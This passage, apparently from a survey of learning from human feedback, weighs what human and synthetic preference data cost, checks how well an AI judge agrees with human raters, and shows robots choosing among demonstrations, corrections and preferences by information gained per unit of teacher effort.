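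### How far the price comparison holds

The $1.30 price per human comparison is the least reliable figure here. Banerjee and colleagues derived it from an earlier project's total spending on a different kind of human data. They found that varying the price between $1.00 and $1.60 had little effect on their results, but Liu and colleagues estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison for their own annotators. At $0.10, the 10,000 comparisons would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000. If the cheaper comparisons were as good, human data would then do better at equal cost on helpfulness for two of the three models, but still not on summaries.

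The price of synthetic data covers running the models that write and choose the answers, but not any human feedback their makers used to train them. A team that can download these models for free can reasonably leave out that expense, but the price doesn't show that the field as a whole could do without human teachers.

The AI judge may also favour answers that resemble another model's choices. To check this, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons for each task. On helpfulness, they agreed with each other 80% of the time and with the AI judge 72% and 76% of the time. On summaries, they agreed with each other only 60% of the time and with the judge 78% and 66%. The judge agreed with them about as often as they agreed with each other. But 50 comparisons per task are too few to rule out a modest bias, and the researchers' 60% agreement on summaries leaves it unclear what a good summary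 is.

Banerjee and colleagues did not test a stronger language model as the teacher, which might raise the level at which synthetic data stops helping, or larger student models, which might respond differently to both sources. But for a team with a few hundred dollars and a small model, synthetic data was clearly the better buy on both tasks.

Neither budget study measured how demanding the work was for people. Two comparisons at the same price can require very different amounts of mental effort, and an annotator paid per comparison has a reason to hurry through the hard ones.

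### Choosing the signal one question at a time

A robot can decide after each answer what to ask for next, instead of following an order or split fixed in advance. Callaghan (2024), in *Exploring Diverse Interaction Types for Human-in-the-Loop Robot Learning*, had a learner choose whichever of demonstrations, corrections, preferences and good-or-bad critiques would be most informative. Choosing among these types made learning faster and more robust. The learner also typically did best when its reward function had the same structure as the teacher's.

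A rule that always picks the most informative question assumes, in effect, that every question costs the teacher the same. This can change which signal it picks. In the earlier example of the owner who wants one of four drinks from a shelf of 16 items, a demonstration took 30 seconds and a preference took 10. Suppose the owner is reliable and takes one of the drinks in the first demonstration. The robot is then about 95% sure which drink is right, and further answers have less to tell it:

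| | Demonstration | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| Bits before any teaching | 1.34 | 0.44 |
| Bits per 10 seconds | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Bits after one demonstration | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Bits per 10 seconds | 0.07 | 0.13 |

If the robot wants the most information per question, it would ask for a second demonstration, which still offers more information than a preference. If it wants the most information for the owner's time, it would switch to preferences, which are now almost twice as efficient. In this example, the robot can work out when to switch from demonstrations to preferences by calculation, so nobody has to fix the order in advance.

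The same calculation could use any other cost, such as money or mental load:

$$\text{next question} = \arg\max_q \frac{\text{information}(q)}{\text{cost}(q)}$$

The effort each signal takes can change, since demonstrations get easier once the teacher has learned the controls. Switching between signals also takes effort, and a tired teacher may be slower at everything. A rule that considers one question at a time would also rarely choose practice that helps only later. Ghosal and colleagues found that the robot needs a good estimate of how reliable the teacher is with each signal, or it will choose the wrong questions.

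Another approach lets the teacher choose the order. In *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, people can guide a robot arm through a whole task, push it to fix part of a movement, or rank several of its attempts. One reward model learns from all three. For each demonstration or correction, software generates slightly altered versions of the movement, and the reward model learns to score the person's version above them. The robot can then calculate a new movement without a long period of trial and error.

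The robot can also ask for preferences, choosing the attempts whose ranking would most reduce its uncertainty. In a user study, participants preferred this system to others that learn from several kinds of feedback, and it learned movements closer to what they wanted.

Letting people choose which kind of feedback to give avoids having to measure their effort. Someone who dislikes the joystick can switch from demonstrating to ranking, whereas a robot that chooses the questions would first have to estimate how much they dislike it. But people don't know what the robot is unsure about, so they may spend a long time correcting a movement that it would soon have got right by itself.
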